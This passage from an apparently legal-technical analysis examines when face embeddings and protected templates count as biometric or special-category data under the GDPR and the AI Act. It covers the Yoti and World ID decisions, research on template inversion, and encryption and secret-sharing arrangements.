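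An operator's best argument against the EDPB rests on the GDPR's wording. Recital 26 already uses singling out to help decide whether a person is identifiable. Article 9(1) uses the stronger phrase "uniquely identifying a natural person", and the negotiators deliberately added the words about purpose. A system that reports "same visitor as at 12:01" has linked two records without establishing which natural person they belong to. An operator that only wants to count distinct visitors can add that its purpose is to produce a statistic, and that recognition is just a step towards it.

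This operator can also object that the stricter rules may apply to the practice that arguably reveals less about visitors. It may need explicit consent from everyone who walks past to keep embeddings for ten minutes so that it doesn't count people twice. But it may be able to rely on its legitimate interests under the ordinary rules to record recognisable video of the same people and keep it for days.

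A good answer to the wording argument is that the words about purpose still matter even if recognition without a name counts as identification, because they exclude systems that sort people by age or gender and research that involves no matching. The GDPR's definition of personal data also does not make identification depend on a name, and people share names far more often than faces.

Calling the purpose statistical does not help much. Such a system compares faces to establish whether they belong to the same person, and the count depends on the answer. The EDPB expressly includes statistical uses among those for which private operators of biometric video surveillance will need explicit consent "in most cases". However, its detailed examples concern adverts, access and VIPs, where the operator acts on the individual, and none involves a short-lived count.

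The EDPB's reading seems better for a system that recognises visitors across days or shows them particular adverts. The argument about odd results is stronger for brief counting, but it is mainly a reason to change the law. Guidelines do not bind courts, and *Breyer*, *Scania* and *SRB* do not settle which reading is correct because they concern identifiability rather than Article 9. But the authorities that impose fines wrote these guidelines together, so an operator that relies on the narrower reading should expect to defend it in court.

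### Age estimation and a stored template in one app

Some products combine a function that falls under Article 9 with one that does not. On 10 March 2026, the Spanish data-protection authority fined Yoti, a British company whose app lets people prove their age or identity online (Digital Policy Alert, *Spanish Data Protection Agency imposed a total fine of EUR 950'000*).

The German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen describes how the app works:

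1. The user scans their face with the phone's camera, and the app checks that it is seeing a live person rather than a photograph or video.
2. The user scans a passport or identity card, and the system compares its photograph with the face from the camera.
3. If they match, the app creates a digital identity profile, and the system stores a face template in the user's account.
4. When the user later needs to prove their age or identity to a website, the app scans the face again and compares it with the stored template.

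Yoti argued that its age-estimation tool estimates a person's age without establishing their identity. It also denied processing special-category data, saying it did not intend the system to identify or authenticate individuals. The authority examined the purpose and architecture of the whole service. It found that Yoti created the template expressly to confirm that the person using the app was the one who had opened the account, and that Article 9 therefore applied.

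This does not make age estimation biometric identification, because the authority's reasoning about the template would not have applied if the app had estimated an age and kept nothing it could match to the user's face. The case also does not decide whether recognising an unnamed person counts as unique identification, since Yoti's users had scanned their identity documents. It supports treating one-to-one verification as unique identification. Biometric Update's *Spain’s AEPD fines Yoti $1.1M for biometric data handling violations* reports that a later match counts as "uniquely identifying" even if the user has already downloaded the app and uploaded an identity document.

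Of the €950,000 fine, €500,000 was for the Article 9 breach, €200,000 for invalid consent to research and development, and €250,000 for keeping data too long, according to PPC Land's *Spain fines Yoti €950,000 over biometric data and consent failures*.

The Age Verification Providers Association, an industry body, objected to the decision in June. Its *Biometrics, Digital Identity and GDPR* (2026) calls the result a "Catch 22". If a stored template is special-category data and the company relies on consent, users must be free to refuse, so the company has to offer another way to log in. But people can share or steal a PIN, and Apple and Google now let groups share passkeys, the cryptographic keys that replace passwords. A teenager could then pass an age check by borrowing an adult's phone and PIN, which the face scan is supposed to prevent.

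These are serious objections to requiring an alternative, but they do not show that the template falls outside Article 9. AVPA values the face scan because it ensures that only the verified person is using the account, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the template is not meant to identify someone uniquely. AVPA also acknowledges that the EU's digital identity wallet framework accepts a PIN as an alternative to biometrics, though it considers this a security weakness. It wants the EDPB to issue guidance on Article 9 and biometric authentication.

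Yoti appealed to Spain's National Court, and the authority confirmed that the fine is suspended while the appeal is under review (MLex, *Digital wallet Yoti sees Spanish GDPR fine temporarily suspended*). The case was still pending on 3 September 2026, when Yoti announced that it would withdraw the app from Spanish app stores on 10 September. Existing users could keep the app, and the company hoped to republish it once the appeal had clarified the law (MLex, *Yoti pulls Spanish ID app after €950,000 fine over processing biometric data*, 2026). Anyone citing the decision as a precedent should check whether the court has since ruled on it.

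### The wider definition in the AI Act

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has its own definition of biometric data, which has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 3(34) defines it as personal data that results from specific technical processing and relates to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. It gives the same examples as the GDPR, facial images and fingerprint data, but leaves out the GDPR's condition that the data must allow or confirm unique identification.

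The omission makes sense because the AI Act covers systems that identify people, systems that infer emotions from biometric data, and systems that use such data to assign people to categories, such as age (Recital 16). The latter two kinds can work with data that is useless for telling two individuals apart.

Suppose a screen in a shop uses a neural network to reduce each viewer's face to eight numbers that describe only apparent age and expression. Thousands of people could produce nearly the same numbers, so the numbers do not allow unique identification and are not biometric data under the GDPR. If the shop can still connect them to a person, for instance because a camera shows who is standing at the screen, they are personal data. They are then also biometric data under the AI Act, because they result from technical processing of a physical characteristic.

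The broader reading of the AI Act's definition is more convincing, although Recital 14 calls for interpreting that definition in the light of the GDPR's. A company could argue that this restores the missing condition. But the condition would exclude some of the data used to categorise people and recognise their emotions, which the same recital mentions as possible uses of biometric data.

The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does. Both definitions cover only personal data, and the AI Act uses the GDPR's meaning of that term, so data that is anonymous for an organisation is not biometric data for it under either law. An embedding good enough to recognise a person is biometric data under both. The AI Act's definition doesn't determine whether Article 9 of the GDPR applies, and the duties under each law need separate assessment. A vendor's statement that its product "does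 not process biometric data" is therefore incomplete unless it names the law.

### A decision sequence, with three cases

An operator can take the questions in this order, separately for each function of a system:

1. Is the data personal for the organisation concerned? If not, neither definition applies.
2. Did software produce it by measuring a bodily or behavioural characteristic? If not, as with an ordinary photograph, it is personal but not biometric data.
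3. Could it distinguish this person from everyone else or confirm a claimed identity? If not, it is not biometric data under the GDPR but may be under the AI Act.
4. Does the organisation use it, or keep it, to recognise a particular person, with or without a name? If so, Article 9(1) applies on the EDPB's reading. If not, the data is biometric but not special-category data on that ground.

A screen at a shop entrance estimates each customer's age and gender to choose an advert. While the software processes the image, the data is personal and results from measuring a face, so the answers to the first two questions are yes.

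The third depends on what the software produces. Estimates of age and gender do not identify anyone uniquely by themselves. In a shopping centre with 30,000 visitors a day, sorting people into 80 ages and two genders would leave an average of nearly 190 visitors in each combination. Such estimates are therefore not biometric data under the GDPR, though they are under the AI Act.

Some products may estimate age from a general-purpose face embedding instead. If that embedding could be used to recognise the customer, it is biometric data under the GDPR too, even if the software discards it immediately. The fourth answer is still no, as long as the shop never compares faces. Before relying on that answer, the shop should ask the vendor whether the software also counts "unique visitors", because that function would need its own assessment.

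**Returning-visitor match.** The shopping centre keeps unnamed embeddings for 30 days to measure how often people come back. The answers to the first three questions are yes, as in row 3. The centre keeps the data to recognise people on their next visit, so the EDPB would also answer yes to the fourth, and the centre needs an exception under Article 9(2).

If "uniquely identifying" instead required a civil identity, the embeddings would be biometric data but not special-category data. This case depends more than the others on how a court resolves the dispute. The centre could avoid the dispute by counting entries without recognising faces, if it doesn't need to count repeat visits.

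In a one-to-one door check, an employee taps a badge and a camera compares their face with the template stored for that badge. The operator knows who the employee is, so the arguments about unnamed people don't apply. The remaining doubt is whether the prohibition in Article 9(1) covers confirming an identity that someone has already claimed. Kindt points out that Article 4(14) covers data that "allow or confirm" identification, while Article 9(1) mentions only "uniquely identifying". She adds that the Council of Europe and data-protection authorities regard verification as less risky because it needs no database.

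Most of the other evidence supports applying Article 9. The EDPB requires explicit consent in its example of face-controlled access to a building, and says a controller relying on Article 9 consent for authentication must offer a non-biometric alternative. A Dutch law that Kindt cites permits biometric processing necessary for "authentication or security purposes", which suggests that the Dutch legislature thought authentication needed an exception. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would likewise add an exception for verification when the biometric data, or the means needed to verify it, is under the person's sole control.

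The Spanish authority took a similar view when it fined a gym chain that had made face recognition the only way in. It held that biometric data used to identify someone, as in access control, is special-category data. The fines totalled €160,000 but were reduced to €96,000 because the chain admitted responsibility and paid voluntarily, according to El Cronista's *Multan con más de 90.000 euros a una cadena de gimnasios*. The gym's system may have compared each face with every member's template rather than one claimed template, so this ruling is weaker evidence about one-to-one checks than the Yoti decision.

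The AEPD (2026), Spain's data-protection authority, announced a new guide to biometric access control on 3 December 2026. The guide distinguishes one-to-one from one-to-many systems and recognises that some biometric systems carry more risk than others. Under the guide, employers can rely on consent only if employees have a free choice and a real non-biometric alternative, without burdens or penalties. A lower risk can make a system easier to justify, but Article 9(1) contains no exemption for low-risk identification.

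The employer should therefore treat the door check as special-category processing and make sure that the camera performs a one-to-one check. If the camera computes a template for everyone in the corridor to see who has enrolled, the EDPB requires an exception for each person it captures, including people who never enrolled, such as couriers.

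## Testing whether a hashed or transformed template can still be matched or reversed

An operator may argue that it has altered its templates too much for them to identify anyone. This can mean that the templates are hard to reverse, so nobody can reconstruct the face or the original embedding, or that they are hard to match, so nobody can tell whether a new photograph shows the same person. Vendors usually claim that their templates are hard to reverse, but most of their products work only if the templates can still be matched.

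### Why an ordinary hash does not work for faces

*Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena, 2025) explains that a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 produces unrelated outputs for inputs that differ even slightly, whereas a face authentication system has to accept inputs that are similar but not identical.

Two photographs of the same visitor might give the embeddings (0.60, 0.80, 0.00) and (0.61, 0.79, 0.02). The cosine similarity of these embeddings is above 0.99, but their hashes are no more alike than the hashes of two strangers' embeddings.

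Rounding the numbers before hashing them can make two hashes match, but it often fails with real embeddings. To one decimal place, both embeddings become (0.6, 0.8, 0.0), so their hashes match. But a real embedding has hundreds of numbers, and the whole hash changes if even one of them rounds differently. If each of 512 numbers had an independent 1% chance of rounding differently, two photographs of the same person would produce the same hash only about 0.6% of the time (0.99⁵¹²). Coarser rounding would raise that figure, but it would also give more people the same hash as someone else.

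To recognise people, a system must produce outputs that are more alike, or more often identical, for two photographs of one person than for photographs of two people. Anyone who can compare the outputs can use this similarity to link records of the same person. If a vendor says it can still recognise returning visitors from their "hashes", it has conceded that it can link their records, whatever function it uses.

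An ordinary hash can still link records if the inputs are identical. The same image file, run through the same software, normally gives the same embedding and so the same hash. Someone with a copy of an employee's staff photograph could therefore check whether that file was used to create a record in a hashed database, but not whether the employee walked past a camera.

If an operator transforms each record with its own random key, two records of the same person need not resemble each other. Anyone who has a record's key can still match that record to a new photograph of the person by transforming the photograph with the same key, so the records are unlinkable only for people who lack the keys. An operator that wants to recognise the person later has to keep the keys.

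Deleting a key stops anyone from comparing new photographs with old records, but it does not remove the similarities among records already made with that key. If the shopping centre in the earlier example had transformed its whole table with one key and then destroyed the key, rows 1, 3 and 4 would still resemble one another. Someone who knew that a particular visitor came through the main entrance at 12:01:07 could still follow that person to the pharmacy. If the centre had used a different key for each row and deleted them all, nobody could make that link unless they could reverse the transformation without the keys, but the centre would have no use for the embeddings either.

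### What ISO/IEC 24745 requires

The international standard on protecting biometric information, ISO/IEC 24745, sets three requirements for protected templates:

- **Irreversibility:** nobody can recover the original biometric information from the template.
- **Unlinkability:** nobody can tell that templates in different systems come from the same person.
- **Renewability:** the operator can revoke a template and issue a new one from the same face that does not match the old one.

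A list of random numbers would meet all three, so testers also have to check that the protected templates still recognise people.

Testers measure irreversibility by trying to reverse templates and counting how often the result matches the original person at a stated threshold. The count depends heavily on whether they assume the attacker can submit pictures to the recognition model, knows the protection method, or even holds the keys.

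Testers measure unlinkability by making several templates per person with different keys and checking whether pairs from the same person are more alike than pairs from different people. One common score runs from 0 (fully unlinkable) to 1 (fully linkable). The same comparison shows whether a replacement template matches the one it replaces. To assess renewability, testers also need to know how many usable keys exist.

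The standard defines unlinkability only for templates made with different keys, which is narrower than the unlinkability that matters for identifiability. A system can meet the standard's definition and still link every visit that its own cameras record. An operator's claim that its templates are "unlinkable" under the standard therefore doesn't establish whether the operator itself can recognise people.

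### Reconstructing faces from unprotected templates

Template inversion generates a face that a recognition system accepts as the person behind the template, but it rarely recovers the original photograph. The attacker trains the software that generates the face on public pictures of other people. Researchers usually assume the attacker has a stolen template and can submit pictures to the recognition model, but can't look inside it.

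Shen, Gan and Xia (2026) made those assumptions in *LBFTI*. They trained their software on 70,000 public face images and tested it on a standard collection of 5,749 people. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the faces they rebuilt from ArcFace templates matched other photographs of the same person 95% of the time. This is harder than matching the original photograph, because the rebuilt face must resemble the person, not just one picture. The rebuilt faces matched almost as often under a recognition model that the attack had not used in training. The success rate fell to about 33% on a collection of celebrities photographed at very different ages, which is also harder for ordinary face recognition.

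In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) rebuilt faces from the templates of 1,000 people their software had not been trained on. They tested the rebuilt faces against four other recognition systems, at a looser false match rate of 1%. On average, the faces passed 77% of the time when the templates came from one ordinary model and 84% when they came from another.

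The best attack also succeeded between 68% and 84% of the time against four models that vendors could market as "privacy-preserving" because they alter the picture before computing the embedding. These models hide the picture from an onlooker but leave the embedding unprotected, so a vendor who calls a model "privacy-preserving" should say which of the two it protects.

Storing only part of an embedding did not reliably stop the attack either. With less than 30% of the embedding's numbers, the attack still succeeded 32.5% of the time against one test system.

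The university researcher who received the shopping centre's embeddings was in a weaker position than these attackers, because she might not have access to the model that produced them. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation in *GMoE-FTI*. Earlier attacks did no better than chance on templates from a model they had not been trained on, with about 1% of the rebuilt faces accepted as matches at a false match rate of 1%. The new method was trained on five kinds of template and tested on seven others. On the six that the earlier attacks could also process, 35% to 47% of its rebuilt faces matched the original photograph, and about 20% matched other photographs of the same person.

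These results weaken the argument that a table of embeddings is anonymous for a recipient who doesn't have the model. They are not conclusive, because the seven models were published academic designs and a vendor's own model might be less similar to the five in the training set.

Inversion works much less well on embeddings from models that were not trained to recognise faces. George, Yeh and colleagues (2026), who work for the identity-verification company Persona, tested four kinds of attack in *From Measurement to Mitigation*. The attacks succeeded 67–100% of the time on face-recognition embeddings, depending on the attack, but at most a few per cent of the time on embeddings from general image models such as CLIP.

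The same researchers found that CLIP embeddings could still help to recognise people. They trained a simple matching program on some people's embeddings and tested it on other people's. At a false match rate of about one in 10,000, it recognised 16–20% of same-person pairs from a celebrity dataset, compared with about 94% for ArcFace. The CLIP result is too low for a door lock but far above chance. George and colleagues also warn that a failed inversion does not prove privacy, since the result depends on the attacker's software and computing resources.

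None of these researchers tested IDEMIA's software, so they have not disproved the company's claim that recreating a picture from its templates is "technically impossible". But a vendor that makes that claim about ordinary face embeddings now needs to support it with test results.

### PolyProtect and the choice of keys

PolyProtect is a published method that transforms each person's embedding with a separate key. It takes five numbers at a time, raises each to a power, multiplies it by a coefficient and adds up the results:

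p = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + … + c₅v₅^e₅

The v's are numbers from the embedding, and p is one number in the protected template. The key consists of the coefficients c, which are different nonzero whole numbers between −50 and 50, and the exponents e, which are the numbers 1 to 5 in some order.

A version with only two numbers shows why matching still works. Take a key with coefficients 3 and −2 and exponents 2 and 1:

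- First photograph, (0.60, 0.80): 3 × 0.60² − 2 × 0.80 = −0.52
- Second photograph, (0.61, 0.79): 3 × 0.61² − 2 × 0.79 ≈ −0.46
- A stranger, (0.80, −0.60): 3 × 0.80² + 2 × 0.60 = 3.12

The two photographs of the same person give similar results. With a different key, such as coefficients −4 and 5 and exponents 1 and 2, the first photograph would give 0.80, which is not close to −0.52.

Someone who knows the key and the result −0.52 can't tell whether the embedding was (0.60, 0.80) or, for example, (0, 0.26), which gives the same result. The full method has the same ambiguity because it turns 512 numbers into 103 if the groups of five don't overlap, or 255 if each group shares three numbers with the next. Infinitely many embeddings fit the protected template, so in a strict mathematical sense nobody can reverse it.

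In *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026) accept that reasoning but find that it gives little protection in practice, because an attacker needs only an embedding close enough to match, not the exact one. They tested 604 people from three datasets, with pictures taken in a studio, on mobile phones and by an infrared camera in a car. Their attacker knew the method, the key and the general distribution of the embeddings under attack. With random keys, the attacker recovered a matching embedding in 68.5–100% of attempts at a false match rate of 0.1%. The original evaluation of PolyProtect had used a weaker attack, which made the method look safer than it was.

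Success here meant recovering an embedding rather than a picture. An embedding is enough to compare the person with other photographs, and an attacker could also try to rebuild the face from it.

As a remedy, the researchers' software generates a random key, transforms the embedding with it and attacks the result. If the attack succeeds, the software discards the key and tries another. Selecting keys this way lowered the success rate at the same threshold to between 0% and 4.4%.

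At the recommended overlap, finding a key took 12 to 30 minutes per person on average, though an operator could test several keys in parallel. The system also failed to recognise people more often, with the false non-match rate rising from 0.1–1.1% to 0.9–8.5%, depending on the dataset and model. At the largest overlap, the software could not find a suitable key for some people.

The low success rates also come from the same kind of attack that the software had used to choose the keys. A better attack might succeed more often, just as this one improved on its predecessor. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues acknowledge this by defining the "worst-case" attacker as the strongest one found so far.

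They also made ten templates per person, each with a different key. The linkability scores were between 0.17 and 0.26, so the templates were hard to link but not perfectly unlinkable. These scores measure only direct comparison between templates. An attacker who has both keys and can invert both templates could compare the recovered embeddings instead, so unlinkability partly depends on irreversibility and on who holds the keys.

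If each enrolment has its own key, an operator can't detect duplicates. An aid agency, for example, would miss someone who enrolled twice to collect extra supplies, because the two templates would not match. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026) therefore examined a single key for everyone in *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings*, and found three ways to choose one that still resists inversion. With such a key, the agency could detect duplicates while holding templates that the known attack can't reverse.

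The shopping centre has the same difficulty with unnamed visitors. At a door check, the system uses the badge to look up that person's key. A returning visitor presents no badge, so the centre has to use one key for everyone or try every stored key in turn, and it can single the visitor out with either method.

### Learned hashes and fuzzy extractors

A learned hash uses a neural network to protect the face template. Engineers may train the network to turn every photograph of a person into a random code assigned to that person, or let it learn its own protected representation. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues think such functions could be more secure because they can be more complex. These functions are also harder to evaluate because nobody designed them explicitly.

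The word "hash" in a product's name is not enough to show how the product works. MLP-Hash, for example, passes the embedding through a neural network with random, untrained weights and reduces the output to ones and zeros. A number called a seed determines the weights and acts as the key.

Han and colleagues attacked MLP-Hash, PolyProtect and SlerpFace, a method that rotates embeddings towards random noise. They trained their software on examples of protected templates and did not give it the person's key as an input. These are the percentages of rebuilt faces that four recognition systems accepted at a false match rate of 1%:

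| What the attacker had | MobileFace | ElasticFace | GhostFaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected embedding | 98.3 | 90.7 | 66.5 | 76.9 |
| MLP-Hash, same seed for everyone | 82.1 | 54.7 | 56.5 | 71.6 |
| SlerpFace | 79.4 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 15.4 |
| PolyProtect, separate keys | 50.3 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 |
| Unprotected embedding, untrained attack | 7.5 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 11.4 |

The last row is a baseline in which the researchers skipped the step where the software learns to interpret the embeddings. Against three of the four systems, the attacks on PolyProtect and SlerpFace did only slightly better than this baseline. Against MobileFace they did much better, so a vendor who reports results from only one system could make either method look safe or broken.

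MLP-Hash offered little protection in this test, but its designers intended each user to have a different seed. The result therefore mainly applies to using it with a shared seed, which is weaker but more convenient for an operator that wants to search a whole database.

A fuzzy extractor corrects the differences between photographs before hashing. At enrolment, the software derives a secret from the embedding, creates helper data, and stores that data with a hash of the secret. When the person returns, it combines the new embedding with the helper data to reproduce the same secret, so the hashes match. This only works if the new embedding is close to the old one.

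The helper data has to contain enough information to correct errors without revealing the face. Prabhakar and colleagues examined three variants of an existing design, including one they had modified themselves. They assumed the attacker had everything in the database, knew the method and could submit pictures to the system. They trained the attack on 9,177 people and tested it on 1,000 others from each of three datasets. Between 61% and 99.8% of the rebuilt faces were close enough to match the original, because the helper data revealed too much.

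Another design protected the embedding after one enrolment but not after a second. From two enrolments of the same image, the researchers recovered the exact embedding for all 1,000 images they tested. Issuing new templates after a breach, which is what renewability is meant to allow, would therefore have made the embeddings easier to recover.

Their own design, Snapper-FE, stores no such helper data. It divides the embedding into 21 groups of 24 numbers, moves each group to the nearest point on a fixed grid and hashes it separately. The system accepts a face if at least four of the 21 hashes match, so a rounding error in one group does not by itself make the comparison fail.

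The attacks on Snapper-FE did no better than guessing, with 0.4–1.1% of the rebuilt faces close enough to match. The system still accepted the right person 67–89% of the time and the wrong person 4.0–5.4% of the time. Taking several photographs at login and using a majority vote raised the true match rate above 92% and lowered the false match rate below 2%. The researchers also proved the design secure, assuming each group of numbers is sufficiently unpredictable, but they have not yet measured whether this holds for real faces.

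Snapper-FE is the closest of these methods to a real hash of a face, but its hashes can still be matched. Checking a login requires the hashing keys, so the system stores them beside the hashes. Anyone with the database and the recognition model can therefore test a new photograph against every record without reversing any of them.

### Sex, age and other attributes

A template may also reveal characteristics of an unidentified person. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues report that others have extracted sex, race, age and hair colour from embeddings. Han and colleagues found in their experiments that faces rebuilt from incomplete embeddings could still show the person's sex and race. They also cite a 2020 study in which Terhörst and colleagues predicted demographic information and social traits.

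Tests of irreversibility don't measure whether a template reveals attributes such as sex. Guessing a person's sex takes roughly one bit of information, while picking one person out of 50,000 takes nearly 16. A protected template could therefore prevent anyone from rebuilding a matching face and still allow a good guess at the person's sex. A vendor who claims that its templates reveal nothing should test for such attributes separately.

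Guessing the sex of a template's owner does not make the template personal data if nobody can connect it to an identifiable person, but the guess becomes information about the owner if the operator can single them out. Article 9(1) of the GDPR also covers personal data revealing racial or ethnic origin, so an operator that sorts recognisable visitors by apparent race may need an exception for that reason too.

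### Narrowing 50,000 people to one or two

How far matching goes towards identifying someone depends on the error rates and the size of the database. Assume that the shopping centre has 50,000 templates, one for each visitor, and that its system has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. Someone searches the database with a new photograph of a person who is in it. The expected number of strangers who match is:

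50,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.5

If the system also finds the right person, the search returns 1.5 candidates on average. The chance that no stranger matches is about 61%, if the comparisons are independent. The search has narrowed 50,000 people to one or two from a single photograph, without needing names in the database or a reconstruction of anyone's face.

The searcher may still identify the wrong person. Suppose the system finds 95% of the people who are in the database. If the searcher knows that the person visited the centre, a single candidate is the right one in about 97% of cases. If there was only a 10% chance that the person had ever been there, that falls to about 17%, because most single candidates then come from searches for people who were never there. The same result can therefore be much stronger evidence for a colleague who saw the person go in than for someone trying photographs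 from the internet.

With a less accurate system, a photograph alone may not be enough to identify someone. At a false match rate of 4%, the lowest figure for Snapper-FE with a single photograph, about 2,000 strangers would match. If the searcher also knows that the person came through the main entrance between 12:00 and 12:05, when only 30 people did, about one stranger would remain. An operator that relies on poor accuracy therefore has to consider the times and places it stores with the templates.

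For protected templates, the calculation applies only to a searcher who can transform the new photograph in the same way. This takes one transformation if the templates share a key, or 50,000 if each has its own PolyProtect key, though each of those takes only a few thousand multiplications. The published error rates for PolyProtect come from comparing strangers whose templates have different keys. False matches may be more common when the searcher applies a stranger's key to the new photograph, because both templates then have the same key, so this kind of search needs its own test.

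### What a regulator can infer from each test

If an organisation can rebuild a face that matches the person's photographs, by means it is reasonably likely to use, it can distinguish that person from others, so a template that can be reversed this way is enough to make the person identifiable. But a reversal test is only informative if the attacker in it has roughly the same means as the organisation. A 95% success rate for an attacker who can query the model is little evidence about a recipient who can't. The results with unknown models are more relevant to that recipient.

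Reversibility is not necessary, because a search with a new photograph can single someone out without reversing anything. The other tests support narrower conclusions:

| Test result | What the regulator can infer |
|---|---|
| Known attacks fail to reverse the templates | A thief would find it harder to obtain faces, but the operator may still be able to recognise people |
| New photographs match the stored templates | Anyone with a photograph, the model and any necessary keys may be able to single people out, depending on the error rates |
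| Templates made with different keys do not match | Someone without the keys would struggle to combine two databases, but a keyholder might not |
| A replacement template does not match the old one | The operator can respond to a breach, but neither template is necessarily anonymous |

A regulator with time for only one test should ask volunteers to walk past the operator's cameras twice and check whether the system links each person's two visits. This tests the product as the operator uses it, including any secret keys, and the regulator doesn't have to attack the templates. If the system links the visits, evidence that the templates can't be reversed isn't enough to show that they are anonymous for the operator.

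If the system does not produce a match, the regulator still needs to find out why. The operator may have turned matching off but kept everything needed to turn it on again, so the means of identification would remain available. If the operator says it has destroyed the keys, the regulator should check backups and the vendor's copies. It should also compare the stored templates with one another, since records made with the same key may still be linkable.

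## Encrypted and split templates, and who can use the key

Anyone with the right key can recover an encrypted template exactly. But an operator doesn't always need the key to recognise people. Some systems compare templates while they are encrypted or split between companies, and tell the operator only whether there was a match. So to judge a claim that templates are "encrypted", you need to know who can recover them and who can learn that two faces match.

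### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the operator encrypts the stored templates with its own key. The software has to decrypt them into memory to compare them with a new face, so the operator can read every template and sees every match. BayLDA, the Bavarian data-protection authority for the private sector, says that a running database keeps the readable data in memory more or less permanently. It considers this kind of encryption useful when someone replaces a hard drive or makes a backup. An intruder in the running system can still obtain the templates, and so can a government that orders the operator to hand them over.

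In the second arrangement, only the individual holds the key. An airport's database might store a traveller's encrypted template while the key stays on the traveller's phone. At the gate, the phone supplies the key, and the system decrypts that one template, compares it with the face at the camera and deletes the readable copy. The operator learns the result and briefly has the readable template, but only when the traveller takes part. It can't search the database for a face in the crowd because it can't read the other records. The arrangement allows verification but not identification, provided the operator kept no copy of the key or the unencrypted template at enrolment.

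Between checks, the operator can't read the record it holds. This alone does not make the record anonymous, since it probably belongs to a named booking and the operator expects the traveller to bring the key. In its draft anonymisation guidelines, the EDPB counts decryption controlled by someone else as a way to identify a person indirectly, if the decryption is reasonably likely to happen.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers it can't read. Write [x] for the encrypted form of x. In a simple scheme, anyone can turn [x] and [y] into [x + y], or [x] into [3x], without decrypting anything. That is enough to compute a cosine similarity. Take the toy embedding A from the first section, (0.6, 0.8, 0), and multiply it by 10 to get whole numbers. The server stores [6], [8] and [0]. When the camera produces B, which becomes (8, 6, 0), the server calculates:

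8 × [6] + 6 × [8] + 0 × [0] = [96]

Whoever has the secret key decrypts this one number and divides it by 100 to undo the scaling, which gives a similarity of 0.96, as before. Nobody has decrypted the stored template. The server in this version receives the new face unencrypted, though more elaborate schemes encrypt that too.

If the operator has the secret key, it can decrypt the templates, so encryption protects them only from others, such as its cloud provider. If a separate company has the key and receives only scores, neither that company nor the operator needs to see a stored template, but the operator still finds out who matches.

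Exact scores can also reveal the template. If the server submits (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) instead of real faces, the decrypted scores are 6, 8 and 0, which are the numbers in the template. An embedding of 512 numbers would take 512 such requests. The company with the key should therefore return only "match" or "no match" and limit the number of requests.

Secret sharing splits a template among several parties. To split (6, 8, 0) between two companies, the software picks random numbers, say (41, −17, 5), and gives them to the first company. The second gets what remains, (−35, 25, −5). Real systems use arithmetic that wraps round at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so that one share alone reveals nothing about the template. When B arrives, each company does the multiplication with its own share:

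First company: 8 × 41 + 6 × (−17) + 0 × 5 = 226

Second company: 8 × (−35) + 6 × 25 + 0 × (−5) = −130

The two results add up to 96. The companies have computed the same score without reassembling the template, although they could reassemble it by adding their shares.

| Arrangement | Who can recover the template | Who can learn of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption at rest, operator's key | The operator, or an intruder in the running system | The operator |
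| Key held only by the individual | The individual, and the operator briefly during a check | The operator, when the individual takes part |
| Homomorphic encryption | Whoever has both the secret key and the encrypted template | Whoever has the secret key, and anyone they tell |
| Secret sharing | The parties together, or anyone who can direct them all | Whoever combines the partial results, and anyone they tell |

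### Recognising people without decrypting

Suppose the shopping centre uses secret sharing. On Monday the system splits a visitor's template and files the shares as record 417. On Thursday the two companies report that a face at the entrance matches record 417. The centre has never seen the template and may have no practical way to rebuild it. But it knows Monday's visitor is back, and it can show that person an advert or send a guard. That is enough to identify the visitor under the EDPB's definition.

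If the centre gives each visitor one free sample, it can use an answer of "known" or "new" to refuse someone a second, without a record number.

The centre would have a better argument if the companies counted distinct visitors and sent it only a weekly total, which might well be anonymous. But if they do the counting on the centre's behalf, the comparisons behind the total are still the centre's processing, and under the draft guidelines such companies are assessed from the centre's position.

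### The Bavarian decision on World ID

In December 2024, BayLDA considered a real system of this kind that uses irises rather than faces. The project, then called Worldcoin and now World, offers a digital credential called World ID, which shows that its owner is human and has registered only once. A device called the Orb photographs a person's eyes and converts the iris pattern into a string of zeros and ones called the iris code. The system compares this code with those of all registered users by counting the positions in which they differ. Someone whose code matches an existing one gets no second World ID and no cryptocurrency for registering.

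The Worldcoin Foundation, based in the Cayman Islands, was the controller. It stored the iris codes in readable form from July 2023 until it introduced secret sharing on 15 May 2024. From then on, two companies, Tools for Humanity and Worldcoin Europe, each stored one share of every code. A new registration worked as follows:

1. The Orb sent the new iris code, still readable, to the project's servers.
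2. Tools for Humanity calculated a partial distance between the new code and each of its shares, and passed the code to Worldcoin Europe.
3. Worldcoin Europe did the same with its own shares and returned the results.
4. Tools for Humanity added the partial distances to find out whether the person was already registered. If not, the system split the new code and each company stored a share.

This first version protected the stored codes, but both companies still saw each newcomer's code.

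The foundation argued that iris codes were not personal data because it did not link them to names or World IDs. It said nobody could produce a usable code from ordinary pictures, because producing one required the Orb's infrared cameras and an unpublished algorithm. It added that it could no longer recombine the shares after the split, and that its contracts provided for a penalty if anyone did.

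BayLDA concluded that the shares were personal and biometric data for the foundation, whether or not it could recombine them. The main reason was that the foundation used the shares to tell whether a particular person had registered before, and then treated that person accordingly. It could do this without merging the shares, and did so every day. "Only the number of calculations has increased", BayLDA wrote. It also didn't matter whether anyone could reconstruct an iris from its code, since the definition of biometric data does not require the processing to be reversible.

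BayLDA also thought that the foundation could recombine the shares. Both companies were its processors and had to follow its instructions, so the arrangement was much like having two employees each run a database. The foundation could change the instructions or waive the penalty. Both companies also used Amazon's cloud under its standard terms, which contained no penalty for merging the shares. On this view, splitting the codes was at most pseudonymisation.

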